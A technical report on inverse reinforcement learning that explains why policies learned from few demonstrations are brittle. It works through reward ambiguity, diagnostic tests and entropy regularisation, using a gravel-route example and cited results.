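# Making inverse reinforcement learning policies less brittle: regularisation and better demonstration collection

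## How a policy is learned through an inferred reward, and why few demonstrations make it brittle

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. An expert does the task a few times, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, and a second algorithm trains a policy (a rule for acting) to do well under that reward. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. IRL suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims but few people could specify how much weight each should get.

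Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so there are usually few of them, and a policy learned from few demonstrations tends to be brittle. It loses much of its performance when the starting state, the environment's dynamics or the input changes modestly. One cause is that a small sample of trajectories may not represent what the expert usually does, which more demonstrations of the same kind would fix. Another is that several rewards may explain the same demonstrations but differ in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not resolve this.

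### States, rewards, policies and occupancy

At each moment the environment is in some state; for a robot crossing a room, the state might be its position. The robot takes an action, such as a step north, and the state changes. The dynamics are the distribution of starting states and the rule for how actions change the state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action (a cost is a negative reward), and the value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average over the $T$ steps of the task. Many formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ just below 1.

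A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory from the expert. The occupancy of a policy, $\mu^\pi$, is how often it visits each state-action pair. The policy's value, usually written $\langle r, \mu^\pi\rangle$, is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same value under every reward, which is why many IRL methods compare the learner with the expert by occupancy.

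Regret is the value lost, under the expert's true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Outside simulations, researchers cannot measure regret directly because they do not know the true reward.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which uses no reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct output, then fits a policy by supervised learning. It takes little compute and, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

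When the policy runs, its own errors can lead it to states that the expert never visited and that its training data therefore don't cover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, where a small slip produces an observation unlike any in the data and the policy's next action is close to a guess. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem to Dean Pomerleau's work of 1988, in which a neural network learned to drive a van from human driving. Because people keep to the road, the network had no examples of getting back onto it.

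How fast do such errors compound? Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classic bound. Let $L$ be the rate at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in the expert's own states, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest total reward that a run can earn. The value lost relative to the expert is then at most of order

$$R_{\max}\cdot T\cdot L .$$

If each step can earn up to 1, then $R_{\max}=T$ and the bound grows with the square of the task's length. For example, a policy that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow this fast even in an environment with only three states.

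Much of that growth comes from how people trained and analysed these policies. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by the negative log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, and a policy that uses the same rule at every time step, the loss in value is at most of order $R_{\max}\log|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. Task length affects this bound only through $R_{\max}$. Consistent with this, longer tasks brought no greater loss in their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled for length. The bound assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates.

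Continuous actions, such as joint torques, are harder. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in $T$. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly if left alone. Their argument uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and a policy that imitates one expert well makes the other system unstable. In their simulation of such a system, every learned policy they tried ended with larger errors than both random control inputs and no input at all.

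That is a worst case, and it did not arise for the walking robot, whose actions are also continuous. The bound covers only imitators that are smooth and deterministic, or nearly so. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulations, and demonstrations that are spread widely enough remove the problem for plain cloning. But because the bound depends only on the form of the learned policy, it applies equally to IRL methods that never interact with the environment. Practice in the environment therefore protects IRL from compounding errors more than inferring a reward does.

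### The loop of inverse reinforcement learning

Most IRL methods run the same loop:

1. Guess a reward, for instance a set of weights on features such as distance, speed and closeness to walls.
2. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to do well under that reward, in the environment or in a simulator.
3. Compare the policy's occupancy with the occupancy in the demonstrations.
4. Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy, lower it where the policy goes more often than the expert, and return to step 2.

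The loop ends when the two occupancies match closely enough. Adversarial imitation learning uses a similar loop, continually adjusting the reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, usually without fully training the policy between adjustments.

IRL's advantage over cloning comes from step 2. During training the policy wanders into states that no demonstration covers, collects the inferred reward there, and so learns how to get back to familiar states. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy copies the expert's right turn at a certain junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. An inferred reward might capture the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies at any junction. Learning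 this way requires access to an environment in which the policy can practise, and it helps only as long as the inferred reward is accurate at the new junctions.

A learner can match the expert's performance without recovering the true reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the learned policy's average feature totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then its value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact. The guarantee holds only for the environment in which the feature totals were compared.

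The whole loop fits in one line, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify as the common basis of maximum-entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\langle r,\mu^{\pi}\rangle-\langle r,\hat\mu^{E}\rangle+\tau H(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle$ is what the policy earns under a candidate reward $r$, and $\langle r,\hat\mu^E\rangle$ is what the demonstrations earn under it; the hat marks an estimate from a finite sample. The inner maximum finds the best policy for $r$, so the difference between the two terms is how far the expert falls short of that policy. The outer minimum picks the reward in the permitted class $\mathcal R$ that makes this shortfall smallest. The last term adds the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of its randomness, weighted by the temperature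 $\tau$.

The entropy term also prevents a reward of zero everywhere from explaining every expert. With $\tau=0$, that reward always attains the minimum, because every policy earns the same return. With $\tau>0$, the best policy under the zero reward chooses actions uniformly at random, so that reward no longer explains an expert who acts differently.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

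The zero reward is an extreme case of a general difficulty. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found it to be large, a condition they called degeneracy. The problem is ill-posed because the data do not determine a single reward. The paper proposed a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This yields a single reward, but one that depends on the heuristic wherever the demonstrations do not settle the choice.

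Constant rewards are the plainest source of ambiguity. Where every run lasts equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step adds the same total to every policy and changes no choice. (If reaching the goal ends the run, the constant does matter, since a charge per step favours short routes.)

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, set it to zero at the end of the task, and replace the reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

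$$r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in turn, each state's potential entering once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $-\Phi$ of the starting state survives. Every trajectory from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. The freedom this gives is considerable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for an expert with an entropy term one may choose the value of every state arbitrarily and still find a reward that yields the observed policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes all such rewards in one formula,

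$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi^{E}(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $f$ is any function of the state. With 100 states and 4 actions the reward has 400 entries, and perfect knowledge of the expert's policy still leaves 100 of them free.

The reward is even harder to determine when the expert always takes the best action. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is an action's long-run value, so the frequencies of the worse actions reveal how much worse they are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that a deterministic expert reveals only which action is best, not by how much.

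Demonstrations also don't fully determine the reward in states they never reach. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. The reward can take any value in states that nobody can reach. In states that an optimal expert could have reached but never did, the reward can still vary greatly, as long as it is not so high that the expert should have gone there.

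None of this matters much while the policy runs in the same environment as the expert. Skalse and colleagues found that, in a fixed environment, trajectories from an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert are in principle enough to compute an optimal policy, whichever of the rewards that fit the demonstrations the algorithm selects. Harm arises when the environment changes. If the new environment has very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward there depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive biases.

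Smaller changes can do the same damage when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 0 in both states has the same average as +100 in A and −100 in B, so no demonstration can distinguish the two. If the odds shift to 60:40 in favour of A, the action is worth 0 under the first reward and +20 under the second.

### The gravel example

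The rest of this report tests each remedy on a small example. A robot can reach its goal by crossing either six steps of floor or one step of floor and one patch of gravel. Each step of floor carries a penalty of 1 and the gravel patch a penalty of $g$, so the routes total 6 and $1+g$. The learner is given the floor penalty but not $g$, which is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 10. All the demonstrations come from a room without gravel.

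| Cost of gravel, $g$ | Floor route | Gravel route | Better route | Regret of taking the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | gravel | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | gravel | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 11 | floor | 5 |

The robot should cross the gravel whenever $g$ is below 5. Can the demonstrations tell it whether that is so? Write $D$ for the whole set of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular $g$ after seeing $D$ is

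$$P(g\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid g)\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac13\big[P(D\mid g{=}1)+P(D\mid g{=}3)+P(D\mid g{=}10)\big]} .$$

In a room without gravel, $g$ does not affect the cost of any route. The expert therefore behaves the same way whether $g$ is 1, 3 or 10, so the three likelihoods are equal and each value has a probability of one third. This holds however many demonstrations there are and however reliable the expert is. The min-max objective cannot distinguish the values either, because no policy in that room has any occupancy on gravel, and changing $g$ therefore changes neither of the objective's reward terms.

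An algorithm will still return a value for $g$. With a penalty on large rewards, for example, it would return $g=1$, the smallest value that fits, and send the robot over the gravel. If $g$ is really 10, that route loses 5 units of reward. When the reward is ambiguous, regularisation (any added penalty or constraint of this kind) can only select among rewards that fit equally well. Evidence about $g$ has to come from an environment that contains gravel.

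### A few trajectories misstate what the expert does

Sampling error is a separate problem that arises even when full knowledge of the expert's behaviour would determine everything that matters. Suppose an expert passes a table on the left 90 per cent of the time and on the right otherwise. The probability that all the demonstrations show the left side is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, with five demonstrations and still 12 per cent with twenty. When that happens, the loop compares a learner that sometimes passes on the right with demonstrations that never do, and lowers the reward on the right until the learner stays away. If the robot later starts on that side, it may make a long detour that the expert would never have made.

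Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace this error to a single term in the objective when the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$. The objective computed from $n$ demonstrations differs from the ideal one only by $\langle\theta,\Delta_n\rangle$, where $\Delta_n$ is the gap between the average feature totals in the demonstrations and the expert's true averages. Once $n$ is large enough, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

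They measure that error relative to the curvature of the objective, which reflects how strongly behaviour responds to a change in each weight. Where the response is weak, a small gap in the averages can change the estimated weight a lot, so an accurate estimate needs many demonstrations. In directions with no curvature, such as $g$ in the gravel-free room, different weights produce identical behaviour and increasing $n$ does not help. Ambiguity is thus the limiting case of sampling error as curvature falls to zero.

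Regularisation is useful in that range because it can stop the reward from fitting chance features of the sample, such as the empty right-hand side of the table. But it may also suppress real preferences that the sample shows only weakly.

### The remedies, in the order to try them

The steps that take the least effort come first. Steps 1 to 5 use only the existing demonstrations, and steps 6 to 8 need more input from the expert.

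1. Find out which failure the policy has, by testing it separately on new starting states, changed dynamics and changed inputs.
2. Regularise the policy, chiefly through the temperature $\tau$, so that small errors in the reward do not swing its choices.
3. Penalise the size and steepness of the learned reward.
4. Train the reward to hold up in new situations.
5. Keep all the rewards that fit, each with its probability, and choose a policy with the whole set in view.
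6. Work out which further demonstration would reduce the likely loss most, and stop asking once that loss is small enough.
7. Have the expert demonstrate in environments that expose the missing parts of the reward, such as a room with gravel.
8. Ask for instructive demonstrations and for recoveries from mistakes, and screen out the bad ones.

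## Finding out which kind of failure a learned policy has

A robot may miss its goal in a new room because it had too few demonstrations, because the inferred reward is wrong in that room, or because it handles the camera view badly. These failures look much the same but have different remedies, so it helps to test for the cause before changing the training.

Every test below should score the policy by something other than the learned reward, such as how often it finishes the task, because training has already pushed the policy to do well under that reward. Each test should also include the expert (or, in a simulator, a policy trained on the true reward) under the same conditions, since some changes make the task harder for anyone. The gap between the learned policy's score and this reference score measures brittleness.

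### Vary the number of demonstrations

You can train policies on random subsets of increasing size, say 5, 10, 20 and 40 demonstrations, with several subsets at each size and several random seeds for each subset. The seeds set the policy's initial weights and the chance events of training. You can train behavioural cloning policies the same way, then test every policy with the expert's starting states and dynamics.

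If performance is still improving at the largest dataset size, the policy is short of data. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is often too little recorded data to estimate the expert's occupancy reliably, and that the resulting models fail to generalise.

The spread of results is often more informative than the average. Differences between subsets of the same size come from sampling, since some subsets may by chance contain no pass on the right of the table, for instance. Differences between seeds on the same subset come from unstable training, which more demonstrations may not fix. However, if only 40 demonstrations exist, every subset of 40 is the same set, so the spread between subsets falls to zero at that size even if the policy is no more reliable.

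A curve that flattens well below the expert's performance is more worrying. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes finite-sample error, optimisation error and misspecification. Under misspecification, the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's behaviour, for example because a robot lacks the side view that its human driver had. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce only the finite-sample error.

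If the cloning baseline beats IRL on the same subsets, the demonstrations contain enough information for a better policy, so the fault lies in the inferred reward or in the reinforcement learning. If both level off at the same low performance, the likely cause is the policy's inputs or its form.

### Start from states the demonstrations lack

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) defines generalisation testing as running a trained policy while altering some part of the process at each step, such as its observations or the dynamics. Changing one part at a time helps separate the possible causes of a failure. A new starting state is the mildest change because the environment stays the same.

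In theory, changing the starting distribution should do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment, they still do after any change in the starting distribution. New starts would therefore not harm a learner that knew the expert's policy in every state and modelled the expert correctly. Real learners see the expert in only some states, so a failure from new starts suggests poor coverage in the demonstrations.

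One can find out what the gap in coverage has damaged by training the policy from the new starts while keeping the learned reward fixed. If the policy recovers, it only lacked training from those starts and needs no new demonstrations. If it still fails, the reward is probably wrong in that region. Regularisation may help if the error comes from a chance feature of the sample, but if the expert never showed the relevant preference, new demonstrations are needed.

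### Change the dynamics

The next test is to alter one physical property at a time in small steps, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the load or the layout of the room. There is no guarantee here like the one for starting states. Skalse and Abate proved that under each of the three standard models of an expert, the learned reward can have the wrong optimal policies when the dynamics change, even with unlimited data and a correct model.

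The same retraining step also helps when the dynamics change. Suppose the floor becomes slippery and the old policy overshoots its turns. If a policy retrained on the slippery floor with the same reward performs well, the reward was sound and the old policy was too closely fitted to one set of dynamics. But retraining can't correct a wrong reward. A robot that learned $g=1$ in a room without gravel would keep crossing gravel however long it retrained, whatever the true cost.

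A mismatch may also be present from the start, when the expert demonstrates on a real robot and the learner practises in a simulator. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the resulting loss in performance for maximum-entropy IRL in terms of the distance between the two environments' transition probabilities, and proposes a more robust algorithm. A simple check is to replay the expert's recorded actions in the simulator and see how far the resulting states drift from the recorded ones.

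### Freeze the reward and train a fresh policy

Adversarial imitation learning adjusts its reward throughout training. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the two are hard to distinguish, so the final reward may be nearly flat. The policy can then be good even though a new policy trained on that final reward would learn almost nothing.

The check is to hold the learned reward fixed and train a new policy from random weights in the original environment, with the same temperature and several seeds. If the new policy does the task about as well as the old one, the reward is enough to teach the task. If not, the reward may only have guided the original training run.

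Comparing the new policy's return under the learned reward, $\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle$, with that of the demonstrations, $\langle r,\hat\mu^E\rangle$, shows whether the reinforcement learning or the reward is at fault. If the policy's return is clearly lower, the reinforcement learning has failed to find behaviour that the reward favours. If its return is as high or higher but it still fails the task, the reward is defective. *PAGAR* addresses this second case, where the inferred reward is misaligned with the task.

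With adversarial methods, it is worth checking early whether the learned reward can retrain a policy in the original environment. If it can't, retraining with it from new starts or in new dynamics will reveal little. A reward can pass this test and still be overfit to the original environment.

### Change only the input

The last test changes what the policy observes, such as the lighting, camera angle or sensor noise, but leaves the environment unchanged. The right action stays the same, so any drop in performance comes from how the policy handles its input.

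Policies learned from demonstrations may be especially fragile to adversarial changes in their observations. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that deep imitation and deep IRL policies were less robust to such changes than policies trained by ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Korkmaz, in *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning*, also reports that ordinary policies are more robust than deep IRL policies in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared the non-robust features that these two kinds of policy learn in the same games.

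The abstracts of these studies give the direction of the difference but not its size, and they do not isolate a cause. One possibility is that the inferred reward responds to irrelevant details of the image and the policy inherits this fault. The results are a good reason to run the test, but a builder can't use them to predict how large the loss will be, especially on a robot. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (2025) found that earlier research had largely overlooked the question for robot manipulation.

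Adversarial training, which trains a policy on inputs altered to mislead it, is a doubtful first choice. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz) found that ordinary training produced more robust policies than the leading adversarial methods. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* (Korkmaz) found that adversarially trained policies also generalised less well. Both papers studied ordinary reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about IRL. A gentler option is to penalise the policy's sensitivity to its input.

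### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The five tests may not clearly identify one kind of failure, which is a wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses. Every IRL method contains such a model, and most assume that the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or maximising reward plus entropy, none of which describes people exactly.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper could not judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, a robot that does not account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the learner's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

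The gravel example shows why more data makes this worse. Put the expert in a room that does contain gravel, and suppose that the expert has not noticed the short route across it and so takes the floor. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\tau=1$ who knew both routes. Under that model, the probability of choosing the floor is

$$P(\text{floor}\mid g)=\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-(1+g)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,5-g}},$$

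which is 0.02 for $g=1$, 0.12 for $g=3$ and 0.99 for $g=10$. From equal starting probabilities, one such demonstration raises the probability of $g=10$ to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to more than 98 per cent. If $g$ is really 1, the robot becomes nearly certain of the wrong value and loses 4 units on every run. A penalty on large rewards would pull the estimate back towards $g=1$, but it would do the same if the expert really did hate gravel. And because $g=10$ explains the data very well, checking the fit on further demonstrations would reveal nothing amiss.

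Short-sightedness has a similar effect. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who plans at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because the better one is further away than that. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew about it.

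### How sensitive is IRL to such errors?

Whether a wrong model of the demonstrator matters depends on the error. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each standard model tolerates, given unlimited data. The Boltzmann-rational model still yields a reward with the right optimal policies if the real demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones, as when someone usually acts optimally but occasionally picks at random. Assuming the wrong temperature does even less harm, because the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the model assumes a perfectly optimal expert, any error in that assumption can yield a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

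Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for practically any model in use, an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite order and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

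A three-state example shows why. A robot can go from A straight to C, or from A to C through B. Raising the reward for the step from A to B by $\gamma x$ and lowering the reward for the step from B to C by $x$ is potential shaping, so $x$ cannot be inferred from demonstrations by someone who discounts at $\gamma$. For anyone who discounts at $\gamma'$, however, this changes the value of the route through B by $(\gamma-\gamma')x$, which is 4 units when $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma'=0.95$ and $x=100$. The error can be arbitrarily large because $x$ can be.

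Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model of the demonstrator is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Their example uses a tiny reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders but both produce nearly random behaviour. An expert worth imitating rarely behaves that way, so the result is probably less serious than it sounds.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, came to a more hopeful view, although they too began with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they constructed a demonstrator almost identical to the assumed one for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction alters the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which they considered unlikely in practice. Under further assumptions they proved that

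$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{E}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the squared error in the reward's parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ departs from the demonstrator's real one, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant $\kappa$ measures how sharply the likelihood of each action curves as the parameters change. Halving this divergence, which is the error in the human model, halves the bound.

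Their experiments supported this. In three small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who misjudged the dynamics, undervalued the future or had not finished learning the game. Small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They cloned a policy from these recordings. As they moved the learner's model step by step from a near-optimal player towards the cloned policy, the reward error fell.

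The two teams differ mainly in their assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, which excludes the hidden $x$ of the three-state example. In their experiments the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which left no room for a hidden component like $x$. Skalse and Abate allow any reward and want a guarantee that holds for all of them. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They call the curvature assumption opaque, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task that violates it.

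Whether the hopeful or the pessimistic case applies depends largely on the reward class. A handful of weights on meaningful features, all of which the demonstrations exercise, is close to the hopeful case, while a neural network that can assign any value to any transition is close to the pessimistic one. Even in the hopeful case, the bound on the average divergence has large constants. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and discounts of 0.99 and 0.95, the bound is 640, which rules out almost nothing. Hong and colleagues also warn that accurate parameters don't guarantee good performance in other environments, since some amplify small errors in the reward.

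It helps to infer the reward several times under different plausible assumptions, such as a shorter planning horizon or a lower discount factor, and see whether the resulting policies differ where it matters. If they do, the demonstrations alone are unlikely to show which assumption is right. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one data set. Asking the expert which options they considered can help, as can watching them do a task whose reward is known. When several people of unequal skill supplied the data, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) offers a way to estimate each person's expertise, though it would not reveal a route that all of them had overlooked.

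### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Performance still rises with more demonstrations, or varies widely between draws | Sampling error | Regularise the policy and the reward, then collect more of the same |
| Results vary between seeds on the same demonstrations | Unstable training | Train for longer, or raise $\tau$ |
| IRL and cloning both level off below the expert | The policy lacks information or flexibility that the expert had | Better inputs or a richer policy |
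| Policy fails from new starts but recovers after practice under the fixed reward | Too little practice there | Train from a wider range of starts |
| Policy fails under new dynamics but recovers after retraining under the fixed reward | Policy fitted too closely to one set of dynamics | Raise $\tau$, or vary the dynamics during training |
| Policy still fails after retraining in the new conditions | Reward wrong or undetermined there | Keep every reward that fits, then seek demonstrations where they disagree |
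| Fresh policy earns as much learned reward as the expert but fails the original task | Reward is flat or misaligned with the task | Penalise the reward's size and steepness, or train it to hold up in new situations |
| Policy fails only when the input changes | Oversensitivity to irrelevant detail | Penalise sensitivity to the input |
| Policy changes with the assumed discount, horizon or set of options | Demonstrator model may be wrong | Question the expert, or observe a task with a known reward |

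## Regularising the policy

Raising the temperature $\tau$ is often the easiest remedy to try, because it needs no new demonstrations and usually means changing one number. A penalty on the policy makes its choices less sensitive to small errors in the inferred reward, and some penalties also keep the policy close to the behaviour the expert demonstrated.

### From reward plus entropy to a softmax policy

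Take a single state in which action $a$ has long-run value $Q(a)$. The regularised policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)+\tau H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires $Q(a)-\tau\log\pi(a)$ to be the same for every action, and since the probabilities sum to one,

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}} .$$

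This is the softmax policy, which has the same form as the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert. The value of the state is then $V=\tau\log\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}$, which approaches the largest $Q$ as $\tau$ falls to zero. In a task with several steps, $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $V$ at the next state, so it includes future entropy as well as future reward.

Substituting the softmax policy back into the objective shows why it is the only best policy. Any other policy $\pi'$ scores exactly

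$$V-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi),$$

and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is positive whenever the two policies differ. Because each reward now has a single best policy, a constant reward can no longer explain every expert.

However, entropy does not make the reward itself unique. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a least-squares rule to choose a representative from the set of rewards that share a policy.

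The softmax form also limits how much small errors in the estimated values change the policy. When two actions differ in value by $\Delta$, the probability of the better one is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in $\Delta$ shifts that probability by at most $\varepsilon/(4\tau)$. In the gravel example, the two routes have equal value at $g=5$. If the learner's estimate of $g$ moves from 4.9 to 5.1, a policy without entropy switches completely from gravel to floor. With entropy at $\tau=1$, the probability of taking the gravel falls only from 0.525 to 0.475.

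### The price of too much entropy

Now suppose the true cost of gravel is 3, so the gravel route costs 4 and the floor route costs 6. The table gives the average cost, with the route treated as a single choice, for a learner who knows the true cost and for one who wrongly believes $g=10$.

| $\tau$ | Probability of gravel, $g$ known | Average cost, $g$ known | Average cost, learner believes $g=10$ |
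|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 4.24 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 4.76 | 5.55 |

Increasing $\tau$ from 1 to 4 raises the well-informed learner's average cost by 0.52 and lowers the misinformed learner's by 0.43. This hedges against a bad belief, but it adds more cost when the belief is right than it saves when the belief is wrong. Average cost is linear in the probability of each route, so a mixture of the two routes can never do better than the better route alone. Entropy reduces the worst-case cost and often makes training more stable, but it doesn't help the learner determine which belief is right.

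Training with a moderate $\tau$ and then running only the most probable action avoids most of the increase in cost, and brings the cost back to 4 when $g$ is known. However, this changes the policy's occupancy, so brittleness tests should use the policy as it will run.

Raising $\tau$ regularises the policy only when something fixes the reward's scale, such as a penalty on its size, a known component like the floor penalty, or freezing the reward while the policy retrains. Multiplying both the reward and $\tau$ by 10 leaves the softmax policy unchanged, so if the IRL loop can scale the reward freely, raising $\tau$ produces a proportionally larger reward and the same policy.

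### Other penalties with a single best policy

Entropy is one of a family of penalties that give a unique best policy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) replaces $-\tau H$ with any strongly convex function $\Omega$ of the action probabilities, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Under a constant reward, the best policy is the one that minimises $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ has only one minimum, a constant reward can explain only one policy.

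Their main result gives a reward that solves the IRL problem for a known expert policy $\pi^E$:

$$r(s,a)=\Omega'(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi^E}\big[\Omega'(s,a')\big]+\Omega\big(\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\Omega'(s,a)$ is the slope of $\Omega$ with respect to the probability of $a$, taken at the expert's policy. With entropy as the regulariser, this reduces to $\tau\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$. Training on this reward minimises the discounted sum of Bregman divergences between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent; for entropy it is $\tau$ times the KL divergence.

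In practice nobody knows $\pi^E$, so Jeon and colleagues estimate the reward by adversarial training. They tested the method on tasks with both discrete and continuous actions.

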